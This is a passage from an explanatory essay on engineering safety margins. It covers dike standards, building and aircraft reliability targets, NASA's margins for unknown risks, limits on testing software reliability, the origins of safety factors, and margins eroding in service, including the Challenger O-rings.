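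Setting the standards takes a political decision as well as calculations. When the government adopted new discount rates, ENW advised that politicians would have to decide whether the standards should change. A change in the discount rate could have a large effect, because the best probability is proportional to it. Lowering the rate from 5.5 to 3 per cent would cut that probability by 45 per cent.

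A standard written as a probability also does not account for measures that make floods less harmful. Den Heijer and colleagues give the example of a dike with a clay core, which breaks more slowly than one with a sand core and lets less water through. The clay dike could safely have a higher chance of failing, but the law sets the same limit for both.

### Targets for buildings

Few engineers could repeat the Dutch analysis for every office block. The Joint Committee on Structural Safety, an international group of specialists, offers a table of targets to use instead. The version below, from its *Target Reliability*, gives the acceptable chance of failure per year, with the reliability index in brackets.

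| Cost of extra safety | Minor consequences | Moderate consequences | Large consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 1 in 1,000 (3.1) | 1 in 2,000 (3.3) | 1 in 10,000 (3.7) |
| Normal | 1 in 10,000 (3.7) | 1 in 100,000 (4.2) | 1 in 200,000 (4.4) |
| Small | 1 in 100,000 (4.2) | 1 in 200,000 (4.4) | 1 in 1,000,000 (4.7) |

The committee sorts structures by the combined cost of construction and failure, divided by the cost of construction. A ratio below 2 means minor consequences, as with a farm building. Offices and flats usually fall between 2 and 5, and hospitals, theatres and main bridges between 5 and 10.

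The target becomes 10 to 20 times as strict when consequences go from minor to large, but 100 times as strict when safety goes from expensive to cheap. Van Dantzig's formula has the same structure, with the cost of protection in the numerator and the damage in the denominator. Köhler's *Target Reliability II* derives the targets from a similar trade-off between the cost of safety and the cost of failure, with an allowance for buildings that become obsolete.

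The formula also explains why the committee recommends a less strict target where loads or strengths are very unpredictable, as with earthquakes. High reliability would cost too much in these cases, so a structure can have a larger physical margin and still be more likely to fail. In the dike example, doubling b to 0.6 metres raises the best height from 1.33 to 2.24 metres, but the acceptable flood risk also doubles, to about 1 in 4,200.

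For the same reason, the committee accepts lower targets for existing buildings, which are expensive to strengthen. It asks for higher targets where a part would break suddenly, because people would have no warning to leave. Köhler thinks the coarse classes suit the information available, but notes that it is hard to decide which class a structure belongs to. The targets leave out human error, so they do not predict how often real buildings will collapse.

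### Targets for aircraft systems

Aviation regulators limit how often a failure may occur according to its severity, without considering cost. A major failure condition, which significantly reduces safety margins or the crew's ability to cope, may occur on average no more than once in 100,000 flight hours. The limit is once in 10 million hours for a hazardous condition, which could kill or seriously injure a few people, and once in a billion hours for a catastrophic one, which would typically destroy the aircraft and kill many people. Sassofia (2024), an aviation training company, quotes the once-in-a-billion figure from the European guidance.

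The limit of one in a billion flight hours for each catastrophic failure came from accident records and a rough guess. Serious accidents had been happening about once in a million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one serious accident caused by aircraft systems in every 10 million flight hours. They assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them.

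Sassofia reports that the limit means nobody expects the failure to happen during the life of all aircraft of one type. For a large fleet, this is slightly optimistic. If 5,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, a failure with a probability exactly at the limit has a 36 per cent chance of happening at least once.

The limit is easier to enforce than the building targets because a manufacturer cannot use expense as a reason for exceeding it. But the rule may require a costly improvement that prevents very little harm, and it does not require cheap improvements to a design that is already within the limit.

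Regulators also set requirements that do not depend on calculated probabilities. Designers must assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however unlikely, and ensure that the failure would not be catastrophic. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) also exempts some equipment from the probability analysis. For example, evacuations vary too much for anyone to calculate a meaningful probability that escape equipment will fail, so the FAA requires particular design features or reliability tests instead.

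### The price of a life

All of these methods involve human lives, and many people object to pricing a life, a discomfort van Dantzig shared. He considered using what the state already spent to save lives, for instance at railway crossings, but the amounts varied enormously. He also noticed that any price he thought acceptable would hardly change the height of the dikes. By his curve, counting each death in 1953 as 30,000 guilders would have added about one centimetre. Doubling the damage figure would have added 23 centimetres, but that would have meant pricing each death at roughly a million guilders, far more than he thought defensible as a general rule.

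This insensitivity weakens the objection in some cases. If one analyst in the invented city valued a life at half the Dutch figure and another at double it, their dikes would differ by only 22 centimetres. With the heavy-tailed curve, the second analyst's margin would be 28 per cent larger than the first's.

An individual risk limit implies a price for preventing a death, even when none is stated. In the invented polder, meeting the limit takes an extra 37 centimetres of dike, which costs €7.3 million. After subtracting the value of the property saved, that is about €14 million for each death prevented, twice the official figure. For buildings, Köhler addresses the price more directly, by asking how much a society can afford to spend on reducing deaths and treating that amount as a minimum. Any finite dike leaves some people at risk, so refusing to discuss a price only hides it. Fairness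 is a stronger justification for the limit than avoiding a price.

### When other people bear the risk

Cost-benefit analysis adds up gains and losses regardless of whose they are. If the Dutch used it alone, a resident of the invented polder would be about 130 times as likely to die in a flood as a resident of the city, because fewer people share the polder's dike. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an online textbook, therefore distinguishes the total effect on society from the distribution of risk, and warns that an economic calculation is often not enough when lives are at stake. The individual limit addresses this problem because no benefit to others can justify exceeding it.

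The problem is sharper when a company keeps the profits and its neighbours bear the danger. Courts can make the company pay for harm it causes through negligence. In the United States, they often apply the Hand rule, named after the judge Learned Hand. A company is negligent if it left out a precaution whose burden, B, was smaller than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the loss, L:

B < P L

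Van Dantzig applied the same test to each centimetre of dike height. In principle, a company that had to pay for all the harm it caused would choose the best margin on its own.

Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2020), in *Safety–Critical Protective Systems and Margins of Safety*, explain why liability fails as a safety incentive for nuclear power. A company becomes liable only after an accident, and liability gives it no reason to protect its neighbours beyond the point where protection improves its profits. US law also caps a nuclear operator's liability, because investors would not build plants without a cap. The cap was $560 million until 1982 and rose to $7 billion after a 1988 amendment.

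Suppose an accident would do $100 billion of harm to others and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year, and a device that prevents it costs $500,000 a year. The expected harm is $1 million a year, so leaving out the device is negligent. But if liability is capped at $7 billion, the owner's expected bill is only $70,000 a year. The owner then saves money by leaving out the device, unless it has enough of its own property at stake. In van Dantzig's formula, replacing $100 billion with $7 billion makes the chosen accident probability about 14 times as high.

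Bankruptcy has the same effect as a legal cap. Even if the 13 trillion yen judgment against TEPCO's former executives had stood, they could have paid only a tiny part of it. Wortman and colleagues conclude that regulators have to impose protection in advance.

Wortman and colleagues also define a margin of safety unusually, as the amount by which a design's chance of catastrophe is lower than the social optimum. By that definition, van Dantzig's optimal dike has no margin, although it can hold back all but the rarest floods. The definition is useful for checking whether a regulator demands more safety than cost-benefit analysis would justify. But they illustrate it only with 27 invented designs, and they concede that the real costs and probabilities are hard to obtain.

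British law asks for more than the Hand rule. Employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which engineers usually call ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". Since a Court of Appeal judgment in 1949, this has meant that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. If "grossly" means a factor g, the best probability in van Dantzig's formula becomes

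p = r b I / (g D)

and the dike rises by b ln g. With a b of 0.3 metres, a factor of 3 adds 33 centimetres and a factor of 10 adds 69.

The law does not fix the factor, so regulators and companies can disagree about what it requires. Britain's Health and Safety Executive adds outer limits to the principle. It generally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public, whatever the benefits, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these limits, the employer has to keep reducing the risk until the next step would be grossly disproportionate.

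Van Dantzig had reached a similar idea. He observed that a country would rather spend a million guilders on dikes than lose a million in a flood, because a flood also brings disease, disorder and shock, perhaps in the middle of a war. He proposed multiplying the damage by a factor to cover human lives and the value of staying in control. He wrote that no science could supply this factor, so the responsible authorities had to choose it.

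### Losses that cannot be repaired

Van Dantzig's formula assumes that people repair the dike within a year and that the land is soon worth as much as before, but he knew this might not hold. If the sea took enough land, the rest of the country might lack the resources to reclaim it, and the loss would jump. He also imagined a flood so large that "the whole national existence becomes impossible", but he could not estimate its probability or its cost.

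A permanent loss makes the discount rate far more important. Suppose that a flood would end a yearly benefit Y for ever. The loss is worth Y/r, and putting that in place of D gives

p = r² b I / Y

Halving the discount rate now cuts the best probability to a quarter of its previous value instead of half. At 4 per cent, losing a region forever counts the same as losing 25 years of its income, and at 2 per cent, 50 years. Van Dantzig found it hard to see why the safety of later generations should depend so heavily on the interest rate at "a rather haphazardly chosen moment".

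He also questioned the use of averages. An insurer with thousands of similar policies can rely on expected cost because good and bad years balance out. A country that loses its most populated region has no other cases to balance the loss. For this reason, the Dutch test for disasters with many deaths gives extra weight to the largest ones, though it changed only six standards.

Some risks have no finite average loss. Suppose the chance of a loss greater than x falls in proportion to 1/x. Losses between €1 billion and €10 billion then add as much to the expected cost as losses between €10 billion and €100 billion, or in any higher tenfold range. The total grows without limit unless the analyst sets a largest possible loss, and the expected cost then depends on that choice. If the loss itself is infinite, the formula gives an infinite dike height.

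With an absolute cap, the authorities don't have to put a value on the loss. They choose the highest probability they will accept for the irreversible outcome, and designers look for the cheapest way to stay below it. The probability still has to be estimated, though, and no operating record is long enough to confirm a figure such as 1 in a million a year. The risks from separate activities also add up. If a hundred independent activities each carry a risk of 1 in a million a year, the chance that they cause the disaster within a century is about 1 per cent. The authorities therefore need to set a total for all activities and divide it between them, as aviation regulators did when they divided theirs between 100 possible catastrophic failures.

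Sometimes no affordable margin is large enough. The JCSS targets for buildings only cover structures whose total cost, meaning construction plus failure, is at most 10 times the construction cost. Above that ratio, if the cost of failure is also large in absolute terms, JCSS calls the consequences extreme and recommends a full cost-benefit analysis, which may conclude that the structure should not be built.

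## How much margin should cover what the designer does not know?

A cap such as 1 in a million a year is useful only if somebody can tell whether a design meets it. For a rocket or a nuclear plant, engineers usually rely on a probabilistic risk assessment. They list the sequences of events that could end in disaster, estimate the probability of each and add up the results. The total leaves out any sequence nobody thought of, and it is too low if the analysts underestimated the ones they listed. NASA's specialists call these unknown and underappreciated risks.

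Both Space Shuttle disasters came from risks that NASA knew about but underestimated. Engineers knew before the Challenger disaster in 1986 that the seals in the booster rockets could fail in the cold, and before the Columbia disaster in 2003 that foam from the external fuel tank could damage the orbiter. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett tried to measure how large such risks usually are compared with the known ones, and to derive a margin from the result.

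NASA projects routinely hold reserves of money, time and weight, and they need them. Apollo cost about 3 times its early estimate and the Shuttle 4.6 times, by the study's figures. But NASA's policies required no reserve on the calculated probability of losing a crew. The agency's safety advisory panel criticised this in its 2014 annual report and warned that the real risk of NASA's new rocket and capsule could be much higher than the calculated one.

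### What the Shuttle estimates missed

Analysts estimated the Shuttle's risk many times. These are their figures for the chance of losing the crew on one flight:

| Date | Method | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Engineering judgement | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1983 | Greater use of failure data | About 1 in 35 |
| 1995 | NASA's first partial risk assessment | 1 in 131 |
| 1998 | A similar partial assessment | 1 in 234 |
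| 2003–2010 | Full assessments after Columbia | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |
| 2011 | Retrospective estimate for the first flight, in 1981 | 1 in 12 |

The last figure comes from *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011), which applied NASA's final risk model, including the lessons of 30 years of flying, to the Shuttle as it had been at earlier dates. The Shuttle improved a great deal over those years, so the estimates from 1995 onwards describe a safer vehicle. Those improvements don't explain why the 1982 estimate was between 80 and 800 times too low.

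Most of that error came from crude analysis. To isolate the rest, Benjamin and colleagues removed from the model what was learned from the two accidents. This lowered the estimated risk for the first flight from 1 in 12 to 1 in 42. Just before the Challenger accident, the full risk was about five times what a detailed assessment would have given at the time. Before the 87th flight, it was about three times what such an assessment would have given.

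The 1 in 12 figure is itself a model's estimate. The Shuttle completed its first 24 flights without a loss, which would have had only a 12 per cent chance of happening if the risk had stayed at 1 in 12. The early risk may therefore have been somewhat lower, which would also make the gap smaller.

Uneventful flights did little to make the shuttle safer. Hamlin found that the risk barely changed over the first 25 flights and fell in steps, mainly after the accidents showed engineers what to fix. But one change raised it by about 80 per cent: NASA stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam, to follow a federal directive, and more debris struck the orbiter.

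### Rockets and reactors

Other rockets have failed often enough that their failure rates can be estimated. Between 1957 and 1999, 390 of the world's 4,378 launches failed, or about 9 per cent. Among the launch systems in the NASA study, 28 per cent of launches failed within a system's first five, compared with 7 per cent of all launches.

Benjamin and colleagues estimated the early failure rate of three rocket families by counting how many launches it took to produce ten failures. Atlas, an American rocket, needed only 19, which gives a rate of 53 per cent. They then compared the early risk from all causes with the early risk from known causes:

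| Launch system | How it was developed | Total risk ÷ known risk |
|---|---|---|
| Soyuz and Molniya | Under extreme time pressure | About 10 |
| Atlas | Under moderately strong time pressure | About 3 |
| Delta | From an older rocket, Thor, with better parts in place of unreliable ones | About 1 |

Most of these rockets never had a probabilistic risk assessment, so the study inferred the known part of the risk from the failure record. The ratios measure how much each rocket improved with experience, which is a rough proxy for how wrong an analyst would have been before the first launch. Other researchers using the same records have found quite different early failure rates, both higher and lower.

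In 1975 the US government's Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core melting at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years and cores had melted in three accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about 1 in 5,000 per reactor per year, four times the predicted rate. Benjamin and colleagues count only Fukushima as a known type of risk. The other two involved poor control-room instruments and operator actions that the analysts had not modelled.

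Three accidents are too few to determine the ratio precisely. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the observed rate runs from about 1 in 24,000 reactor-years to 1 in 1,700, so the prediction could have been about right or nearly 12 times too low. The study also gives a ratio of ten, based on the two accidents in the first 4,000 reactor-years, but counting over a period that ends soon after an accident makes the rate look high. The prediction was also for American reactors, and Chernobyl was a Soviet design.

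The study found similar ratios elsewhere. Early failure rates of various mechanical and military systems, adjusted for better technology, were three to six times what the known risks would explain. A standard method for estimating human error assumes that people who are constantly short of time make mistakes five times as often.

### NASA's suggested margins

If unknown risks are m times as large as the known ones, the total is (1 + m) times the calculated risk. To keep the total within a tolerable level, the design must therefore satisfy

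calculated risk ≤ tolerable risk / (1 + m)

Suppose a space agency will tolerate a 1 in 100 chance of losing a crew, and unknown risks are four times the known ones. The calculated risk must then be at most 1 in 500, which leaves a margin of 4 in 500 for the unknown risks. A capsule with a calculated risk of 1 in 150 would appear to meet the agency's limit comfortably, but its expected total risk would be 1 in 30.

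The study suggests values of m for different kinds of project. The last column applies each value to the same tolerable risk of 1 in 100. "New technology" here includes existing technology that engineers have combined in new ways or scaled up beyond their experience, and systems whose parts depend closely on one another.

| m | Conditions | Main evidence | Highest calculated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
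| 0 | At least 125 operating cycles of the same or an equivalent system, with signs that the risk has settled | Shuttle, Atlas, Delta and Soyuz/Molniya after 125 flights | 1 in 100 |
| About 1 | New system without new technology, little time pressure, safety ahead of cost and schedule, inclusive management | Delta, first 75 flights | 1 in 200 |
| About 2 | New technology, moderate time pressure, cost and schedule at least level with safety, fairly hierarchical management | Atlas, first 75 flights | 1 in 300 |
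| About 2 | New technology and significant time pressure, but safety ahead of cost and schedule, and inclusive management | Shuttle, if it had started with the improvements made after Columbia | 1 in 300 |
| About 4 | New technology, significant time pressure, cost or schedule at least level with safety, fairly hierarchical management | Shuttle, first 75 flights | 1 in 500 |
| Up to 9 | Technology well beyond existing knowledge, extreme time pressure, cost or schedule well ahead of safety, very hierarchical management | Soyuz and Molniya, first 75 flights | 1 in 1,000 |

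The study multiplies the known risk instead of adding a fixed amount because many safety measures also reduce risks that nobody has listed. After the Columbia accident, for example, astronauts photographed the orbiter's surface in space to look for damage from foam, and the photographs could also reveal damage from micrometeoroids. But multiplying works only if the safety measures are general. If a team with a calculated risk of 1 in 500 and a true risk of 5 in 500 halves the calculated figure by fixing a few specific faults, the true risk falls by only a tenth, and m rises from 4 to 8. A team that works through its list of known faults to get under the limit can therefore use up its margin without making the system much safer.

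The evidence for the individual values is thin. Most rows depend on a single launch system, and the researchers judged each programme's priorities and management after they knew how often it had failed. The Delta row conflicts with the study's own finding that Delta had almost no unknown risk at the start, which means m should be close to zero. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that most of their data come from spaceflight and describe the values as typical magnitudes for guidance. They warn against using the values with an assessment that deliberately leaves out important risks.

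The evidence for having some margin is much better than the evidence for any particular size. Space and reactor records, data on mechanical equipment and studies of human error all suggest that new, complex systems under pressure are several times as dangerous as their analysts calculate. Omitting the margin means assuming that unknown risks are negligible, which is the least supported assumption. An agency with no better data could reasonably use a factor of five for a new spacecraft, but it should not treat the difference between four and six as meaningful.

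### Why testing cannot fill the gap

A long enough test would make the guesswork unnecessary, because it would expose a system to unknown risks as well as known ones. If each trial has a probability p of failure, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

To show that a spacecraft's risk is below 1 in 100, an agency would need about 300 flights without a loss, more than twice as many as the Shuttle ever made. The same rule shows why NASA's first row does not apply to very safe systems. After 125 flawless cycles, the failure probability could still be as high as 2.4 per cent. That limit is useful for a rocket, but it is almost no evidence that an aircraft system will fail less than once in a billion hours, as it must.

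Demonstrating that aircraft limit would take three billion hours of failure-free testing. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years to log those hours. A single failure would raise the requirement to 4.7 billion hours.

The problem is worst for software, because its failures come from design mistakes rather than wear, and these mistakes may stay hidden until a particular combination of inputs occurs. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

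They also considered whether engineers could extrapolate from how a program improves as its errors are corrected. In one experiment, a program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after its first correction and on 0.08 per cent after its sixth. At ten inputs per second, the aircraft requirement allows about three failures in a million billion inputs. If the program kept improving at the same rate, its programmers would have to remove 23 errors to meet that requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The other five programs in the experiment would need between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Testing is feasible only for slow systems that engineers can test much faster than the systems normally run. For a system that receives one input a day, testing would take about 16 months if each test took a tenth of a second.

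Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and sees it run for t₀ hours without failing should put the chance that it runs for another t hours at

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 faultless hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50 per cent, and the chance of another million is 0.1 per cent. An observer who wants even odds of a million faultless hours, but can test for only 1,000, must have roughly that much confidence before the test begins, because the test adds very little.

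Debugging brings diminishing returns because the errors that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, testing for nearly 12 times as long made the average time between failures only 3.6 times as long. In some other large systems, about a third of the errors each showed up only once in 5,000 years of running. Correcting an error can also introduce a new one, so engineers have to start building confidence in the system again after a correction.

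### Can other evidence replace testing?

A developer's record gives limited assurance about its next system. If a method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, an observer with no prior opinion should still give the next one a 1 in 12 chance of failing. This calculation assumes that the new system is similar to the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of similarity for software.

Another option is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and combine their outputs by voting. Experiments cited by Littlewood and Strigini show that this helps, but much less than it would if the versions failed independently. Different teams make similar mistakes, and some inputs are hard for every version, much as one flood can disable several generators.

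A mathematical proof that a program matches its specification leaves open whether the specification fits the real world. Structural engineers face the same uncertainty and cover it by making a beam stronger than the calculation requires. That works because a beam that holds 150 tonnes will also hold 100. But a program that handles a heavy workload may still fail on a light one with an awkward combination of inputs. For most software failures, the designer has no single quantity like load to increase, so extra strength has no clear equivalent.

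Two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, wrote that their main argument still held. Cheap computers had made enormous simulated tests possible, but the doubt was now about whether the simulation and the program that checks the answers were right. They also said they had not set a universal numerical limit, because the limit depends on the system and on what evidence engineers can collect. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is more positive, arguing that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one useful case and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

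Regulators still have to decide whether to approve systems whose safety nobody can demonstrate. The aviation industry certifies software largely by checking that developers followed good practice. Littlewood and Strigini object that good practice does not guarantee extreme reliability, and that engineers have collected little evidence of how much it helps. They would rather regulators admitted that confidence is limited. A regulator could then refuse the system, or openly accept a less strict target for its first years of use.

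### Safety factors or probabilities?

If neither analysis nor testing can establish a very small probability, designers might do better to require a fixed safety factor instead of using probabilities. Engineers and philosophers have argued about this for decades.

Two structures with the same safety factor of 2 can differ 25-fold in their chance of failure, as the earlier comparison of loads and strengths showed. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* argues that because load and strength both vary, their ratio does too, so no single value of the factor has any engineering meaning. It proposes using the probability of failure instead. Unlike a uniform factor, probabilities also let designers compare different dangers and spend money where it removes the most risk.

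Supporters of safety factors reply that designers often do not really know the probabilities. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, points out that designers must also protect people from hazards that nobody can give a meaningful probability. Two analyses of the Shuttle, about a year apart, put the risk at 1 in 35 and 1 in 10,000, and a designer could have justified almost any margin with one or the other. A factor is also easy to apply and check. Clausen and Cantwell, in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, describe such rules as ways to reach a decision from incomplete data when people cannot or will not wait for more. On this view, a factor of 1.5 can be a sensible rule even if it is not the correct value.

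In *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, Doorn and Hansson (2011) conclude that designers need both probabilistic analysis and safety factors. They consider probabilistic analysis most useful for setting priorities and judging the effect of safety measures, and safety factors indispensable where probabilities have no clear meaning. Their argument for safety factors is persuasive as long as the unforeseen danger acts on the quantity the factor increases. A stronger wing can resist an unforeseen gust, but a larger factor on the Shuttle's planned flight loads would not have stopped foam from piercing its heat shield.

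### Where the aircraft factor of 1.5 came from

US rules require an airliner's structure to withstand 1.5 times the limit load, which is normally the highest load its designers expect in service. *Factor of Safety*, a US Air Force history (Muller and Schmid, 1978), traces the 1.5 to a series of judgements by military engineers rather than to a calculation.

In 1900 Wilbur Wright told his father that he was building his machine to carry about five times his own weight. By the 1920s, American engineers assumed that aircraft were about twice as strong as they needed to be, but flight tests soon contradicted this. In 1924 the pilot James Doolittle pulled up so sharply that the wings carried 7.8 times the aircraft's weight. Its designers had allowed for only 8.5 times, so the real safety factor in that manoeuvre was about 1.09.

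In tests on another fighter around 1930, the loads on the tail reached two thirds of the design value. One report assumed that the proper factor was 2 and concluded that tails should be stronger. A second report assumed a factor of 1.5 and treated the same measurements as support for it. Aircraft at the time regularly flew at two thirds of their design load without damage. The Army Air Corps made 1.5 a general requirement in March 1934. It chose not to cover the most violent manoeuvres on record, because that would have meant designing for 15.75 times the aircraft's weight. An engineer who helped write the requirements later called the factor an opinion about what was representative of service flying.

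The Air Corps had already used a factor of 1.5 for tails before it adopted the aluminium alloy that many engineers believe the number came from. That alloy breaks at about 1.5 times the stress that permanently bends it. The aluminium in use at the time would have given a factor of about 1.7.

Engineers still disagree about what the factor of safety is for. In 1939 a senior Air Corps engineer considered lowering it, but dropped the idea after hearing that the factor covered fatigue, inaccurate stress calculations and variations in the thickness of the metal. Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, agree that it covers variations in thickness, but not mistakes in analysis, poor design, weak materials or faulty manufacturing. In their view, it mainly protects against loads above the limit. An extra 50 per cent of strength will absorb some errors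 whatever its intended purpose, but each error leaves less strength to withstand those loads.

Zipay and colleagues also give a simple model of how the safety factor affects reliability. It assumes that loads follow a bell curve centred on zero and that the structure always breaks at exactly the required strength. If the limit load is n standard deviations from zero, the breaking load is n times the safety factor, also in standard deviations. The weight savings below come from a formula fitted to aluminium aircraft built between 1930 and 1950.

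| Safety factor | Structural weight saved | Chance that a load breaks the structure, if the limit is 3 standard deviations | The same, if the limit is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | – | 1 in 290,000 | 1 in 740 |
| 1.4 | 4% | 1 in 75,000 | 1 in 390 |
| 1.25 | 10.5% | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 160 |

With the limit load set at three standard deviations, cutting the factor from 1.5 to 1.4 saves 4 per cent of the structure's weight but makes failure about four times as likely, which supports keeping 1.5. But the top row also supports the critics, because the same factor gives failure probabilities that differ 400-fold depending on how cautiously someone chose the limit load. These probabilities also assume a bell curve, which is a guess about rare gusts.

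Experience has not shown that a safety factor of 1.5 is the best value. Airliners rarely break up in the air, though several did in storms and severe turbulence between 1963 and 1981. Others survived loads beyond their limits, including a Boeing 747 that fell about 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes in 1985 and reached 5 g. This record also depends on cautious limit loads, tested materials and regular inspections, so it shows that the whole system works, but not how much the factor contributes or whether 1.4 would have been nearly as safe.

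Spacecraft use a safety factor of 1.4. It came from a study of a booster for the X-20, a military spaceplane, and was originally used with a separate factor of 1.1 against permanent bending. NASA programmes later accepted 1.4 without the second factor. To compensate, they controlled the loads more closely, for example by updating the flight software on launch day to suit the wind.

### Combining the two

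Most modern practice mixes the two approaches. As early as 1969, *Safety Factors and Probability in Structural Design* proposed combining an allowable risk with an uncertainty factor, so that engineers could use judgement where information was incomplete. Larsen and Raju's *Moving Aerospace Structural Design Practice to a Load and Resistance Factor Approach* recommends partial factors for aerospace structures, like those in the Eurocodes. NASA's suggested margin is also a mixture, because requiring 1 in 500 when 1 in 100 is tolerable applies a safety factor of five to a probability.

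Neither approach helps much against a serious mistake. Thorburn and MacArthur argue that too much attention to partial factors disguises the main danger to the public, gross error in design or construction. In theory, the calculated probability of failure could include such errors, but *Reliability based structural design* (Vrouwenvelder, 2014) notes that engineers still use other protections, such as designing structures to be robust.

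A large safety factor can even make mistakes more likely to go undetected. Some spacecraft engineers came to believe that a structure with a factor of 2 did not need testing. The idea apparently spread from a few special cases, including Air Force payloads that had already passed strength tests and needed only small modifications to fly on the Shuttle. Zipay and colleagues call the practice unacceptable because a factor of 2 cannot make up for an error in calculating which parts carry the load.

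## How are margins used up after a system enters service?

A machine that enters service with a safety factor of 2 may have a much lower one ten years later. Wear reduces the load a part can carry, and changes in how the machine is used increase the load on the part. People can also decide that an unused margin is spare capacity. The turbine blades in the Space Shuttle's main engines lost margin in all three ways.

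Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the 1986 Challenger disaster, described how this happened in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. NASA seems to have started with a rule from aviation: an engine could run for half as long as two test engines had each run without failing. In one of the fuel pumps, blades were found to be cracked after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. Aviation regulators count a crack as a failure, so their rule would have set the limit at about 690 seconds, but NASA set it at 1,375. An earlier inspection, at 1,100 seconds, had found no cracks, so these could have started at any time between the two inspections. Later tests produced cracks at 1,150 seconds.

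The engines usually ran at 104 per cent of their rated power, but NASA planned to use 109 per cent for heavier payloads. Engineers estimated that blades would crack in about half the time at 109 per cent. The engines ran for roughly 500 seconds per mission, so the limit allowed five missions at 104 per cent and two at 109.

NASA defended its limit by counting a blade as failed only if it broke completely, which had never happened. It argued that inspectors would find any cracks between flights, before they became dangerous. Feynman accepted that this might be right, since three engines had run for about 3,000 seconds with a few cracked blades and none had broken. But he asked how anyone knew that cracks would always grow that slowly.

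### Why margins tend to shrink

Rasmussen (1997) argued in *Risk management in a dynamic society* that competitive organisations naturally drift towards accidents. In his model, people work within three boundaries: bankruptcy, an unacceptable workload and unsafe operation. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and staff find easier methods to avoid overwork. Both pressures push work towards the safety boundary. People learn which shortcuts save money or effort through small everyday variations in how they do a job.

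Backup protections can hide this drift. When one of several protections lapses, nothing visible happens, so people relying on the others don't know they are less protected.

A good safety record can hide it too. Suppose that a structure starts with a margin of four standard deviations above its average yearly load, and that its owners give up a tenth of the remaining margin each year. If the loads follow a normal distribution, the risk grows like this:

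| Year | Margin, in standard deviations | Chance of failure that year | Chance of no failure so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 1 in 32,000 | Over 99.9% |
| 4 | 2.9 | 1 in 560 | 99.7% |
| 7 | 2.1 | 1 in 60 | 97% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1 in 16 | 85% |

By the seventh year the yearly risk has risen more than 500-fold, but the owners will almost certainly still have a perfect safety record. Marais (2005) argues in *A New Approach to Risk Analysis* that performance and safety conflict because organisations measure performance over the short term but can observe safety only indirectly, over the long term.

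Rasmussen based his model on accidents such as the capsizing of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise at Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. Extra equipment, overloaded lorries and too many passengers had made the ship less stable. Its operators had also moved it to Zeebrugge, where the berth required a different docking procedure, and put the crew under time pressure. People in different departments had made these decisions to save money or time, and none of them could see the combined effect.

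Accident cases can show that drift came before a disaster, but not how often organisations drift without a disaster or stop drifting in time. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduced the drift in a computer simulation. The simulation implemented Rasmussen's ideas, so it supports his logic more than his claim about real organisations.

### Challenger's O-rings

Each of the Shuttle's two booster rockets was a stack of steel segments filled with solid fuel. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, and putty was supposed to keep hot gas away from them. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, expected the gas to touch the rings. On the Shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, the gas burned away 0.053 inches of one ring.

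After a flight in February 1984 damaged two more rings, Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches. A ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in a laboratory test, so NASA kept flying. Further tests raised that figure to 0.125 inches. The apparent safety factor depended on which numbers people compared:

| Erosion | Erosion at which a test ring still sealed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
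| 0.053 inches, the deepest found in a joint between segments | 0.125 inches | 2.4 |
| 0.090 inches, the calculated maximum | 0.095 inches | 1.06 |
| 0.171 inches, found in a nozzle joint in 1985 | 0.125 inches | 0.7 |

Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, used the first comparison when he told the commission that the margin was a factor of two and a half. A commission official replied that NASA's flight reviews had relied on the second comparison, which gave a margin of about 5 per cent.

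NASA officials had also claimed a safety factor of three, because the erosion on one flight reached only a third of the depth at which a test ring failed. Feynman objected that if a new bridge's expected load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, because its design has already failed. The O-rings were not supposed to erode at all, and nobody understood why the damage varied from flight to flight. Thiokol predicted erosion from a curve drawn through scattered measurements, some of them twice as high as the curve, so real erosion could easily be double the prediction.

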